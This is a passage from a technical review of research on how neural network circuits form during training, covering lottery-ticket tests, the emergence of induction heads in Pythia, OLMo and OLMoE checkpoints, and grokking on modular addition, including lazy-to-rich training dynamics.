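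*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale* tests the conjecture more directly. Frankle and colleagues trained the weights that survived pruning twice from the same starting values, once alone and once as part of the full network, with the data in the same order. If training the full network also trains the ticket inside it, these weights should change in similar ways both times. In Lenet, the surviving weights ended up closer together across the two runs than weights chosen by a randomly rearranged mask did. In a small ResNet trained from step zero, the two sets of changes were at right angles, and the mask from pruning did no better on these measures than a random one. The two runs were much more alike when the surviving weights started from their values at step 500. The conjecture is therefore at least a plausible description of training in Lenet, but in the ResNet it fails at initialization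 and becomes plausible only after the network has begun to learn.

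## Watching induction heads appear in language models

Experiments with masks and frozen weights show what a random network can do under those restrictions. To study ordinary training, researchers save checkpoints and search each one for a circuit already known from finished models. The induction circuit suits this method because it appears early in training, in models of very different sizes, and a simple test on random tokens detects it.

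### A bump in the loss

Later work starts from the account by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They analysed 34 transformers at the AI company Anthropic. The small ones had 1 to 6 layers and trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 50 steps. The full-scale ones had 4 to 40 layers and up to 13 billion weights, but only 14 or 15 checkpoints each.

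"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. The score is the difference between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. To find induction heads, the paper tests each model on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and make the model more likely to predict that token (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head can't pass the test by storing which words usually go together.

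Both measures rose at the same time. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning stayed below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) at first, then climbed to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or between 1 and 3 billion in the small models. A gain of 0.4 nats means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability late in the text as near its beginning.

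Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. The curve normally flattens as training goes on, but here it briefly became steeper. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change. In large models it took up perhaps 1–2% of training. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning, as one would expect if the circuit needs two layers.

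They also looked at which predictions changed in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. After the phase change, a model was much better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would produce both the improvement and the mistake.

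In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the full-scale models, so the evidence there is mostly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. They noted that something else could have caused both changes, such as a general ability to pass information from one layer to the next. A change to the architecture that made induction heads easier to form also made in-context learning improve earlier, so the match in timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

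Olsson and colleagues set out to explain in-context learning, and their design can't show where the induction heads came from. They trained each model once, and all the models on a given dataset got the same examples in the same order, so we can't tell from these runs whether a different seed would have produced different heads. They also warned that the mechanism behind in-context learning can change while the in-context learning score stays constant, and four years later there was good evidence that it does.

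### One head from start to finish

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed individual heads through the training of three much-studied public models. Pythia 1B trained on 300 billion tokens, OLMo 1B on about 3 trillion, and OLMoE on about 5 trillion. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, meaning that each token passes through only part of the network. The study covers ten checkpoints each for Pythia and OLMo, and eight for OLMoE.

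The test consists of 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Somewhere in each sequence a token A is followed by a token B, and the sequence ends with A again. A head's induction selectivity is its attention from the final A to B, divided by a baseline for attention spread evenly over the other positions. A head with no preference scores 1, and Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if it scores at least 50.

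Xu also measures how varied a head's output is. Take the 2,000 vectors that the head produces at the final A, one per sequence, and work out what share pᵢ of their total squared size lies along each of their main directions. The participation ratio is

PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A head whose output always points the same way has a ratio of 1. If the output is spread evenly over 27 directions, the ratio is 27.

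The strongest induction head in the finished Pythia is L4.H4, which is head 4 in layer 4. It developed as follows:

| Tokens of training (billions) | Induction selectivity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.13 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.54 | 0.2 | 27.4 |
| 1.07 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| 6.3 | 171.8 | 48.1 |
| 21 | 150.7 | 35.6 |
| 80 | 147.9 | 26.4 |
| 300 | 181.6 | 28.3 |

Near initialization, the head attended to the right token about as much as to others. After 0.54 billion training tokens, it attended to the right token less than to others. The score was only about 4 after 1.07 billion training tokens, but by 6.3 billion it had reached 172, close to its final value.

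The output became varied much earlier, with a tenfold rise in the participation ratio between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. Xu found the same order in every final induction head sampled from the three models: the ratio had risen by the time selectivity crossed the threshold. This doesn't show that the circuit was half-built, because the ratio doesn't measure anything specific to induction. Xu calls it a general indicator of specialized computation, but it may not indicate even that in untrained heads. In a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu reports that heads in the first layer of Pythia models start with ratios of around 60 because their random attention picks up a bit of everything, and lose most of that variety in training. The early rise in L4.H4 shows only that its output had begun to depend on the text in some way.

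The flat scores at the start of training are strong evidence against the crudest selection view, that the random network already contains a working induction circuit and training only strengthens it. No head in Pythia passed Xu's threshold at any of the sampled checkpoints in the first billion tokens, and the head that later scored highest did no better than chance. If a working circuit had been there, the test should have found some sign of it.

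Xu's results don't rule out the other senses of "already there". Xu tested the heads with the whole network connected, which would hide a strong ticket, and a winning ticket or an initial advantage need not show in a head's attention before training. Checking for a winning ticket would require training part of the network alone, and checking for an initial advantage would require comparing runs, but Xu had only one run of each model.

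The baseline score fits the lottery-ticket story in which the induction circuit starts from a head with evenly spread attention. But untrained heads generally spread their attention widely, so this wouldn't explain why the circuit forms from one head and not its neighbours.

### Heads that leave and heads that join

If training selected a circuit early and then refined it, the first induction heads to appear should still be the induction heads at the end of training. Xu checked this by testing every head at every checkpoint, instead of only tracing the final induction heads back through training. Xu measured the overlap between the first and final circuits as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either. It was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE, and it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100.

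The figures are similar, but the histories behind them differ. The numbers of heads below follow from the overlaps and Xu's count of how many final heads had appeared by each checkpoint.

| Model | Heads in first circuit | Stayed | Dropped out | Joined later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

OLMo kept its first head and added two more, including one whose selectivity rose from 1 to 56. Pythia and OLMoE lost some of their best heads. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the top two heads in the first circuit fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. In Pythia, head L5.H7 started at 164, close to L4.H4's 172, and then fell to the threshold.

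A head can stop attending in the induction pattern and still contribute to induction, so Xu also switched off groups of heads and measured how often the model's top prediction on the random sequences was correct. The finished models score only 4–5% on this test, so Xu compared each ablation with several ablations of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

Pythia's three departing heads really did leave the circuit. Switching them off at the checkpoint where the circuit first appeared lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. In the finished model, switching them off made no difference (accuracy rose by 0.3 points), whereas switching off the final circuit lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, nearly all the accuracy the model had. The three heads had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token of any text.

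In OLMoE, the heads that stopped doing induction still contributed to performance. Switching them off lowered it by 10.3 points early on and 4.0 at the end. Xu traced the difference to what each head became. Removing the one that became an attention sink had almost no effect by the end (0.3 points). Head L6.H1, whose induction selectivity fell from 156 to 1, became a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to that token's earlier occurrence. Removing it alone still lowered performance by 3.1 points. Another OLMoE head had attended to duplicates throughout training and never scored above 1 for induction, yet removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

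Xu concludes that L6.H1 changed roles within the circuit, since finding the earlier occurrence is one step of induction. This is plausible. Olsson and colleagues had seen signs in GPT-2 that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which looks one place further along. But the ablation shows only that the duplicate-token head matters, not how its information reaches the prediction, and OLMoE is the only one of the three models in which heads changed in this way.

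These results complicate any search for an initial advantage, because the induction heads in a finished model are not always the ones that training favoured first. A researcher who examined the starting weights of only Pythia's final induction heads would miss three of the first five. They would also include L7.H0, which wasn't in the circuit at 6.3 billion tokens and only later reached a selectivity of 113. Its starting weights may have helped it later, but they didn't put it in the first circuit. The fairer test is to predict the first circuit from the starting weights, and then ask separately why some heads keep their place.

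### The algorithm outlasts the heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, had already found the same turnover for tasks other than induction. They extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at checkpoints across all 300 billion tokens of training. In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, regardless of size.

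The task they studied most closely is completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit for this has three steps. First, induction heads, along with duplicate-token heads in most of the models, detect that "John" has appeared twice. Other heads use this information to turn attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output, while another group of heads lowers the probability of the repeated name.

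Individual heads took on and lost roles during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, with no lasting drop in performance. To test whether the method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the step before it. They disabled the heads thought to supply the information for a step, then divided the resulting damage by the damage from disabling every head that could have supplied it. The ratio stayed stable even as the heads performing each step changed. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer.

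So the algorithm persisted while the components changed, at least on this task. But Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the model at the end of training and then tested earlier checkpoints for it, starting only once every type of head was present. The result therefore covers only what happens after a circuit forms. They say that circuits extracted from checkpoints where the model can't yet do the task are generally not meaningful. They also chose simple tasks, and thought that harder ones with more possible solutions might behave differently.

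Later studies also found that behaviour stayed stable while the parts producing it changed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows the heads that Pythia models use to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. A few heads did most of the matching at any one time, but no model had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the final step, 143,000.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares ten training runs of the 160-million-weight Pythia, each with a different seed. All ten finished with between 91% and 99% accuracy on the John-and-Mary task. In two of the runs, a single head was enough to carry the answer on at least 90% of prompts. Four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and in the last run the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five. The size of the smallest sufficient set also changed within runs, in 106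 of 161 comparisons between successive checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy.

The algorithm therefore lasts much longer than any particular set of weights that carries it out, so whether training keeps a circuit often depends on which of the two "circuit" means. The natural explanation is that the algorithm keeps lowering the loss on the training data, so other heads take over whenever one stops carrying it out. This explanation gives the data a larger role than the selection view does, although the first set of heads may have made the later ones easier to form.

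### Stages in a two-layer model

The previous-token half of the induction circuit is hard to isolate in billion-weight models. The order in which the circuit's parts appear is easier to see in a much smaller transformer, which Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The model has two attention layers with eight heads each and about 3 million weights, and it was trained for 50,000 steps. They followed its development using a quantity called the local learning coefficient.

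The coefficient measures how tightly the loss pins down the weights. Let w* be the network's current weights, and let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within t of the loss at w*. The coefficient is

λ = −lim log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)] as t → 0

The coefficient λ is the number of times the volume halves when the tolerance t halves. With one weight and a loss of w², the acceptable weights lie between −√t and √t, so V(t) = 2√t. Halving t divides this by √2, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ = 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights leave the loss nearly the same, and mathematicians call such a point more degenerate. The coefficient is a measure of complexity because a network with a high one needs its weights specified more exactly.

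*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) applied this measure to single heads by varying one head's weights while holding the rest fixed. The curves of each head's value over training looked alike early on and then separated. Heads with the same function followed similar curves, and a standard clustering method could sort the heads into their types from the curves alone. Induction heads ended with low values, which is consistent with their following a simple rule, while heads that had memorized many common word sequences ended with high values.

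The early similarity fits the construction view but isn't strong evidence for it, because the coefficient measures complexity, and two equally complex heads can still differ in which function they are more likely to develop. The coefficient also has to be estimated, since nobody can compute the volumes directly. The method perturbs the weights at random and averages the rise in loss, but its justification assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the values.

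The model went through five stages. It first learned which token tends to follow which, and then longer and looser sequences. Previous-token heads developed in the third stage, which ended at around step 8,500, and induction heads in the fourth, which lasted until step 17,500. In the fifth stage the model converged. At step 8,500, the heads that ended up as previous-token and induction heads were helping to predict simple word sequences, which they had largely stopped doing by the end of training. So at least part of the circuit came from heads that had already learned a different function during training.

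*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) brings together several measurements of this circuit. One tracks how strongly the induction heads' keys draw on the previous-token heads' output. This link between the circuit's two halves began to strengthen around step 2,000, grew gradually, and then grew faster from about step 8,500. The induction heads' prefix-matching scores and the model's in-context learning changed mostly after that, in the fourth stage.

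For about 6,500 steps, the parts were connecting while the capability hardly changed. *Embryology* also measures susceptibility, by perturbing a head's weights and recording whether the changes that harm the model overall also harm its prediction of a particular token. For repeated pairs of tokens, susceptibility stayed small until about step 2,000, then rose slowly until shortly before step 10,000, when it began to rise faster. Two quite different methods therefore show growth starting at about the same time.

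This is direct evidence that training assembled the circuit from parts, since a finished circuit that only needed strengthening would have had its link from the start. But the slow growth doesn't explain why heads 6 and 7 of the second layer became the induction heads. Wang and colleagues trained three more copies of the model and found a strikingly similar overall organization, although different heads performed tasks such as induction. The copies differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, so either could have determined which heads became induction heads.

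### How sudden the change was

In the small model, in-context learning changes fairly quickly in the fourth stage, while the link between the heads changes slowly and starts much earlier. How sudden the change looks therefore depends on which of the two researchers measure, and also on how often they save checkpoints.

Olsson and colleagues saved their full-scale models at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on. Step 2,048 came at 2.15 billion tokens. For the models that kept the same batch size, the next checkpoints fell at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one lies inside the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. Almost any growth within that window would look like a jump, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the shapes of these curves are harder to judge. Their small models are better evidence because they have around 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens. In those models, the change was quick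 compared with the rest of training, but it still took up to 2,000 weight updates.

Xu's table for L4.H4 has a similar gap, between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. A separate check in the same paper found that the best induction head in Pythia already scored 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so most of the rise must have happened between steps 512 and 1,000. Pythia's developers released no checkpoints between those steps, so the public checkpoints can't show whether the score rose steadily over the 488 steps or jumped within 20 of them.

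For other models, the public checkpoints start too late to show induction heads forming. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the heads usually emerge between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training, and that the first public checkpoint of the OLMo models it considers comes after 4 billion. In Xu's study, the first OLMoE checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens and already contains five induction heads, so that run can't show how they formed. To avoid this problem, *Predicting the Emergence* trained its own small models, with 30 checkpoints in the first billion tokens and the earliest at 250,000.

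Even with frequent checkpoints, the date a circuit appears depends on how researchers define appearance. A threshold of 50 turns a continuous score into a yes or no, so a head that climbs steadily from 40 to 60 seems to switch on. The date can also depend on whether researchers measure a head's attention pattern or the model's reliance on that head. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compares where heads attend with what happens when researchers disable them. In Pythia at step 512, the previous-token heads already had their characteristic attention pattern, but the model did not yet depend on them. In OLMo at step 1,000, the model already depended on the heads that later attend to the first token, although that pattern had not yet formed.

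The Pythia case fits the order of events in the two-layer model. At step 512, previous-token heads were in place, but L4.H4 had an induction selectivity of only 4. The first half of the circuit existed by then, judging by attention patterns, but ablating it did not yet make a difference.

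## Watching a network learn modular addition

A small network that learns modular addition is easier to study than a language model, because its finished circuit can be written in a few lines of trigonometry. Checkpoints of a language model can show when an induction head appears, but nobody can write down everything the model computes. With the small network, researchers can measure how much of the circuit exists at every step of training and test Wentworth's proposal that training only selects from functions already available at initialization.

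Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and a sum that reaches p starts again from 0. With p = 12, for example, 9 + 5 = 2.

### Success long after memorization

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4, so they could learn any order among the numbers only from the examples.

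In the most dramatic run, the network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing for the first 100,000 steps and approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking. The delay was longer with less training data. On a task about combining permutations, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing another percentage point of the table raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%.

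Judged by test accuracy alone, a network learning modular addition seems to find the rule suddenly. It might have moved randomly among solutions that fit the training data until it reached one that generalizes, in which case there would be no construction to observe.

### How the trained network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. Its four attention heads feed a layer of 512 neurons, and the output layer scores each of the 113 possible answers. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. The network began to generalize after about 10,000 steps.

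Its algorithm uses waves that repeat a whole number of times, k, over the numbers 0 to p − 1. This number k is the wave's frequency, and w = 2πk/p is the angle that corresponds to an increase of 1. To add a and b, the network does the following:

1. The embedding layer turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Each number is now an angle on a circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
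3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)) with a similar identity. This is 1 if c is the right answer, and less than 1 otherwise.
4. The output layer adds up these values over several frequencies to get the score for c.

The second step requires multiplication, which attention can perform. In two of the four heads, the attention proportions and the content they multiply are waves at the same frequency, so the output contains products such as cos(wa)cos(wb).

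When p = 7, the sum 5 + 4 is 9, or 2 modulo 7. At frequency 1, each unit is a turn of 360°/7, or about 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The cosine of the summed angle is (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434), or about −0.22, and its sine is about 0.97. These values belong to an angle of 102.9°, which is the angle for 2. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 7, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it started.

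The possible answers then get these scores:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the answer 2 scores highest, but 1 and 3 come fairly close. Adding the other frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another.

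This matters more when p is large. With p = 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost the same as the right answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

They tested their account by removing parts of the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies left the network unable to do the task, while removing everything else cut its loss by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

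### The circuit grows while test performance looks flat

Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to any earlier step and split the network's scores into the part at those frequencies and the rest. They used this to define two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores. It is low if the general circuit can do the task by itself.
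- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies, so losing five of them should do little damage. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memory, and rises as it comes to rely on the circuit.

Training fell into three periods. Each step used all the training pairs, so a step here is also one full pass through the data.

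| Period | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat and low | Flat and high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 steps, the ordinary losses hardly moved while the network shifted from memorized answers to the trigonometric algorithm. It still performed poorly on unseen pairs because the memorizing weights only added noise to the scores for those pairs. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies, the restricted network generalized earlier in training than the full network. The full network improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorizing weights, by which time the circuit was largely complete.

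These results make it very unlikely that the network found the solution by chance. They also count against the idea that a working circuit was there from the beginning. In the first 1,400 steps, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was fitting its training data without the five frequencies.

But a circuit that grows gradually could still have had an initial advantage, and these measures aren't suited to finding one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from an analysis of the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss tracks the five frequencies the trained network uses, so it can't show whether some of the other 51 also began to grow and then died out. Nanda and colleagues also tried computing excluded loss for every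 frequency separately and taking the highest value, with broadly similar results. That doesn't require knowing the final frequencies in advance, but it follows only the strongest frequency at each step.

The circuit formed only under some training conditions. Without weight decay or other regularization, the network memorized its training pairs and excluded loss never rose. When trained on 10% or 20% of the table, it had not generalized after 40,000 steps, and with 60% or more it generalized right away. All these runs started from the same kind of random weights. A supporter of the selection view could reply that the data and weight decay select the circuit, and a leading explanation of grokking does describe it as a competition between circuits.

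### Competition between two circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) starts with a network that already gets every training example right. The network can lower its loss further only by giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores generally need larger weights, which weight decay opposes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. When a memorizing circuit and a general circuit both fit the training data, training strengthens the more efficient one at the other's expense. Grokking happens if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

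The general circuit costs the same however many training examples there are, whereas the memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each additional example. There should therefore be a critical size of training set at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived two new predictions from this and confirmed both:

- A network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if its training continues on a small enough part of the data. They called this ungrokking. When they reduced the training set below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, and this size was the same for different strengths of weight decay.
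- Near the critical size, the two circuits might end up sharing control. They found at least 6 clear cases among 200 training runs. In one of them, accuracy rose late in training but only to 83%.

Ungrokking shows that even a finished circuit lasts only while the training data favour it.

The theory explains which of the two circuits training keeps, but not where either comes from. To test their reasoning, Varma and colleagues also built a simulation in which both circuits were fixed lookup tables and gradient descent could change only how strongly each contributed. Training could therefore only select between existing circuits, yet the simulation reproduced the loss curves of grokking. They point out that in a real network the circuits are themselves learned. So we can't determine from loss curves whether training selects a circuit or builds it.

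In the simulation, the general circuit developed slowly because Varma and colleagues gave it a smaller starting value. They don't know what makes it slow in real networks, or how the random initialization and efficiency together determine which circuits gradient descent finds. Their theory also relies on weight decay, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay, but weaker.

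### Lazy and rich training

Wentworth's more specific version of the selection view assumes that the network stays close to its linear approximation throughout training, so the derivatives ∂f/∂θ at initialization act as a fixed set of features.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) call this kind of training lazy. In rich training, the derivatives change, so the network can reach functions outside the original set. Kumar and colleagues propose that lazy training produces the memorizing solution in grokking, and that the network generalizes only after it begins to learn new features.

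Researchers can check for this with a quantity called the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∂f/∂θ(x) · ∂f/∂θ(x′)

The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), measures how much a small training step that raises the output for input x also raises the output for x′. In lazy training, K stays the same throughout.

The kernel also shows why modular addition is hard for a lazy network. Suppose p = 113 and the training data includes the pair (5, 4) but not (6, 3). Both pairs have the answer 9, so learning one should help with the other. But an untrained network treats the numbers as arbitrary symbols, and the two pairs have no symbol in common. On average over random initializations, the kernel between (5, 4) and (6, 3) is the same as the kernel between (5, 4) and (6, 2), even though (6, 2) has a different answer.

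Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, used this symmetry to prove that a network whose features stay fixed cannot learn the addition table from a small share of the examples. Shuffling the labels of the table's rows, columns and answers leaves it exactly as hard for a randomly initialized network to learn. Fixed features would therefore have to work equally well for every shuffled table, and no fixed features can do that from so few examples. For some constant C, a predictor of this kind trained on fewer than C · p² of the p² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of a predictor that always outputs zero.

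A network that learns new features can need fewer examples, because it can learn from them which symbols belong together. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that about p^(5/3) pairs are enough for a two-layer network to generalize, if it fits its training data confidently while keeping its largest weights small. That share of the table shrinks as p grows. In their experiments, gradient descent found such networks.

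They also showed that in one version of the task, lazy training of a wide enough network can fit all the training data. This agrees with Wentworth's claim that the tangent space contains functions that fit the data perfectly. But the function that lazy training finds does badly on unseen pairs, as memorization does.

The proof has two gaps. It concerns squared error, and a network can have a large squared error while still ranking the right answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues expect a similar result for accuracy but have not proved it. The theorem also doesn't specify the value of C, so we can't use it to determine whether 30% of the table for p = 113 is too little.

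They measured the kernel in two-layer networks and a one-layer transformer, and found that it barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically. These measurements matter because the delay in generalization alone wouldn't have shown that the features changed. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found delayed generalization even in linear regression, where the features can't change.

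So in these networks, Wentworth's premise roughly holds during memorization but fails before the network generalizes. In his terms, training selected a ticket that memorizes, and the circuit that does modular addition formed later, from features that had changed.

This is compatible with Zhong and Andreas's transformers learning modular addition with random, frozen internal layers. Training could still change the embeddings as much as necessary, and in the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the embeddings turn numbers into angles. Freezing some weights doesn't make training lazy if the others can still learn new features.

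### What ends the lazy period

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that the change from lazy to rich training can be sharp. They considered networks that start with large weights, α times some standard set θ̄, and train with a small weight decay λ. At first, weight decay shrinks the weights but hardly changes their proportions, so at time t they are approximately

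θ(t) ≈ α · e^(−λt) · θ̄

While this scale is large, tiny changes in the proportions are enough to fit the training data, and the features stay nearly the same. The scale reaches 1 when t = ln(α)/λ. Around then, small changes are no longer enough and the network has to learn new features.

According to this formula, halving the weight decay doubles the wait, and so does increasing α from 10 to 100. Lyu and colleagues saw the same tendency in a two-layer network trained on 40% of the pairs for p = 97. Under standard settings, the network fitted the training data within a million steps and generalized after about ten times as many. Larger starting weights or less weight decay delayed generalization. The proof assumes smooth functions, so it doesn't strictly apply to this network, which sets negative values abruptly to zero.

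Leaving the lazy regime doesn't always improve generalization. Lyu and colleagues also constructed a classification problem on which the lazy solution generalizes perfectly, but further training suddenly makes generalization worse.

Weight decay isn't always necessary either. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular addition with p = 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. It still grokked, even though the overall size of its weights increased. In other experiments, they multiplied the network's output by a constant. A large constant makes small changes to the weights have a large effect on the output, which keeps training lazy for longer. When they made the constant small enough, the delay disappeared, including in the transformer design that Nanda and colleagues used. Mohamadi and colleagues got a similar result in two-layer networks by starting with smaller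 weights, although learning then took longer overall.

These interventions are better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because they change how lazy the training is and the delay changes with it. The transformer result is less clear than the others because the transformer was trained with an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) points out that under such an optimizer, the updates are no longer comparable once the output is rescaled.

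Kumar and colleagues also varied how well the initial features suited a simpler task, fitting a quadratic function. Networks with worse initial features took longer to generalize but ended with lower test error, because they had to learn better features. If training only selected from the initial features, these networks should have ended with higher test error.

### Where the new features come from

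Later theoretical work mostly supports this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training as a fast approach to the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich one. But the role of weight size is still disputed. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) says that weight size is widely observed to correlate with grokking, but that it is unclear whether it plays a causal role.

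The lazy-to-rich account describes how features change but doesn't explain why they turn into waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) stresses that gradient descent won't necessarily find waves just because they can represent modular addition. Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) offers an explanation for networks with one hidden layer.

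In the simplest case it works as follows. At first, the output weights are random, so the error signal that reaches the hidden neurons is mostly noise. The output layer learns to fit the training data using whatever random features the hidden neurons provide. Weight decay keeps this fit slightly imperfect, and the remaining error carries information about the right answers back to the hidden neurons. Each neuron's weights w then change in the direction that increases

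E(w) = ½ ‖Ỹᵀ σ(Xw)‖²

Here X is the list of inputs, σ is the neuron's nonlinear function, and Ỹ is the list of correct answers with their average subtracted. E is large if the neuron's activity is closely related to the correct answer. Tian proved that for modular addition with odd p, every local peak of E is a wave with a single frequency if the neurons square their input and the data is the full addition table.

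The experiments fit this sequence. In training with p = 71 and 40% of the pairs, the output weights changed a great deal first, and the hidden weights changed afterwards. The network generalized only with weight decay.

On this account, the network first fits the data using its random features, and the remaining error then drives it to build better ones. The data determine where the peaks are. With too few examples, the peaks that generalize disappear and the neurons settle on features that don't. The starting weights may still determine which peak each neuron climbs, but no neuron has to begin with a wave in its weights.

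*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives selection a larger role late in training. It describes three stages of grokking in two-layer networks, in which weight decay removes unneeded frequencies and turns a noisy pattern of waves into a clean one. This is a kind of selection, but it acts on a pattern that training has already shaped.

### Beyond addition tables

Modular addition has an exact solution, and a single circuit can carry it out. Nanda and colleagues needed extensive manual work to understand even this network, and their measures apply only to this task. Varma and colleagues expect larger models to contain many families of circuits that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. In their theory, the sharp switch depends on no circuits falling between the memorizing ones and the general ones.

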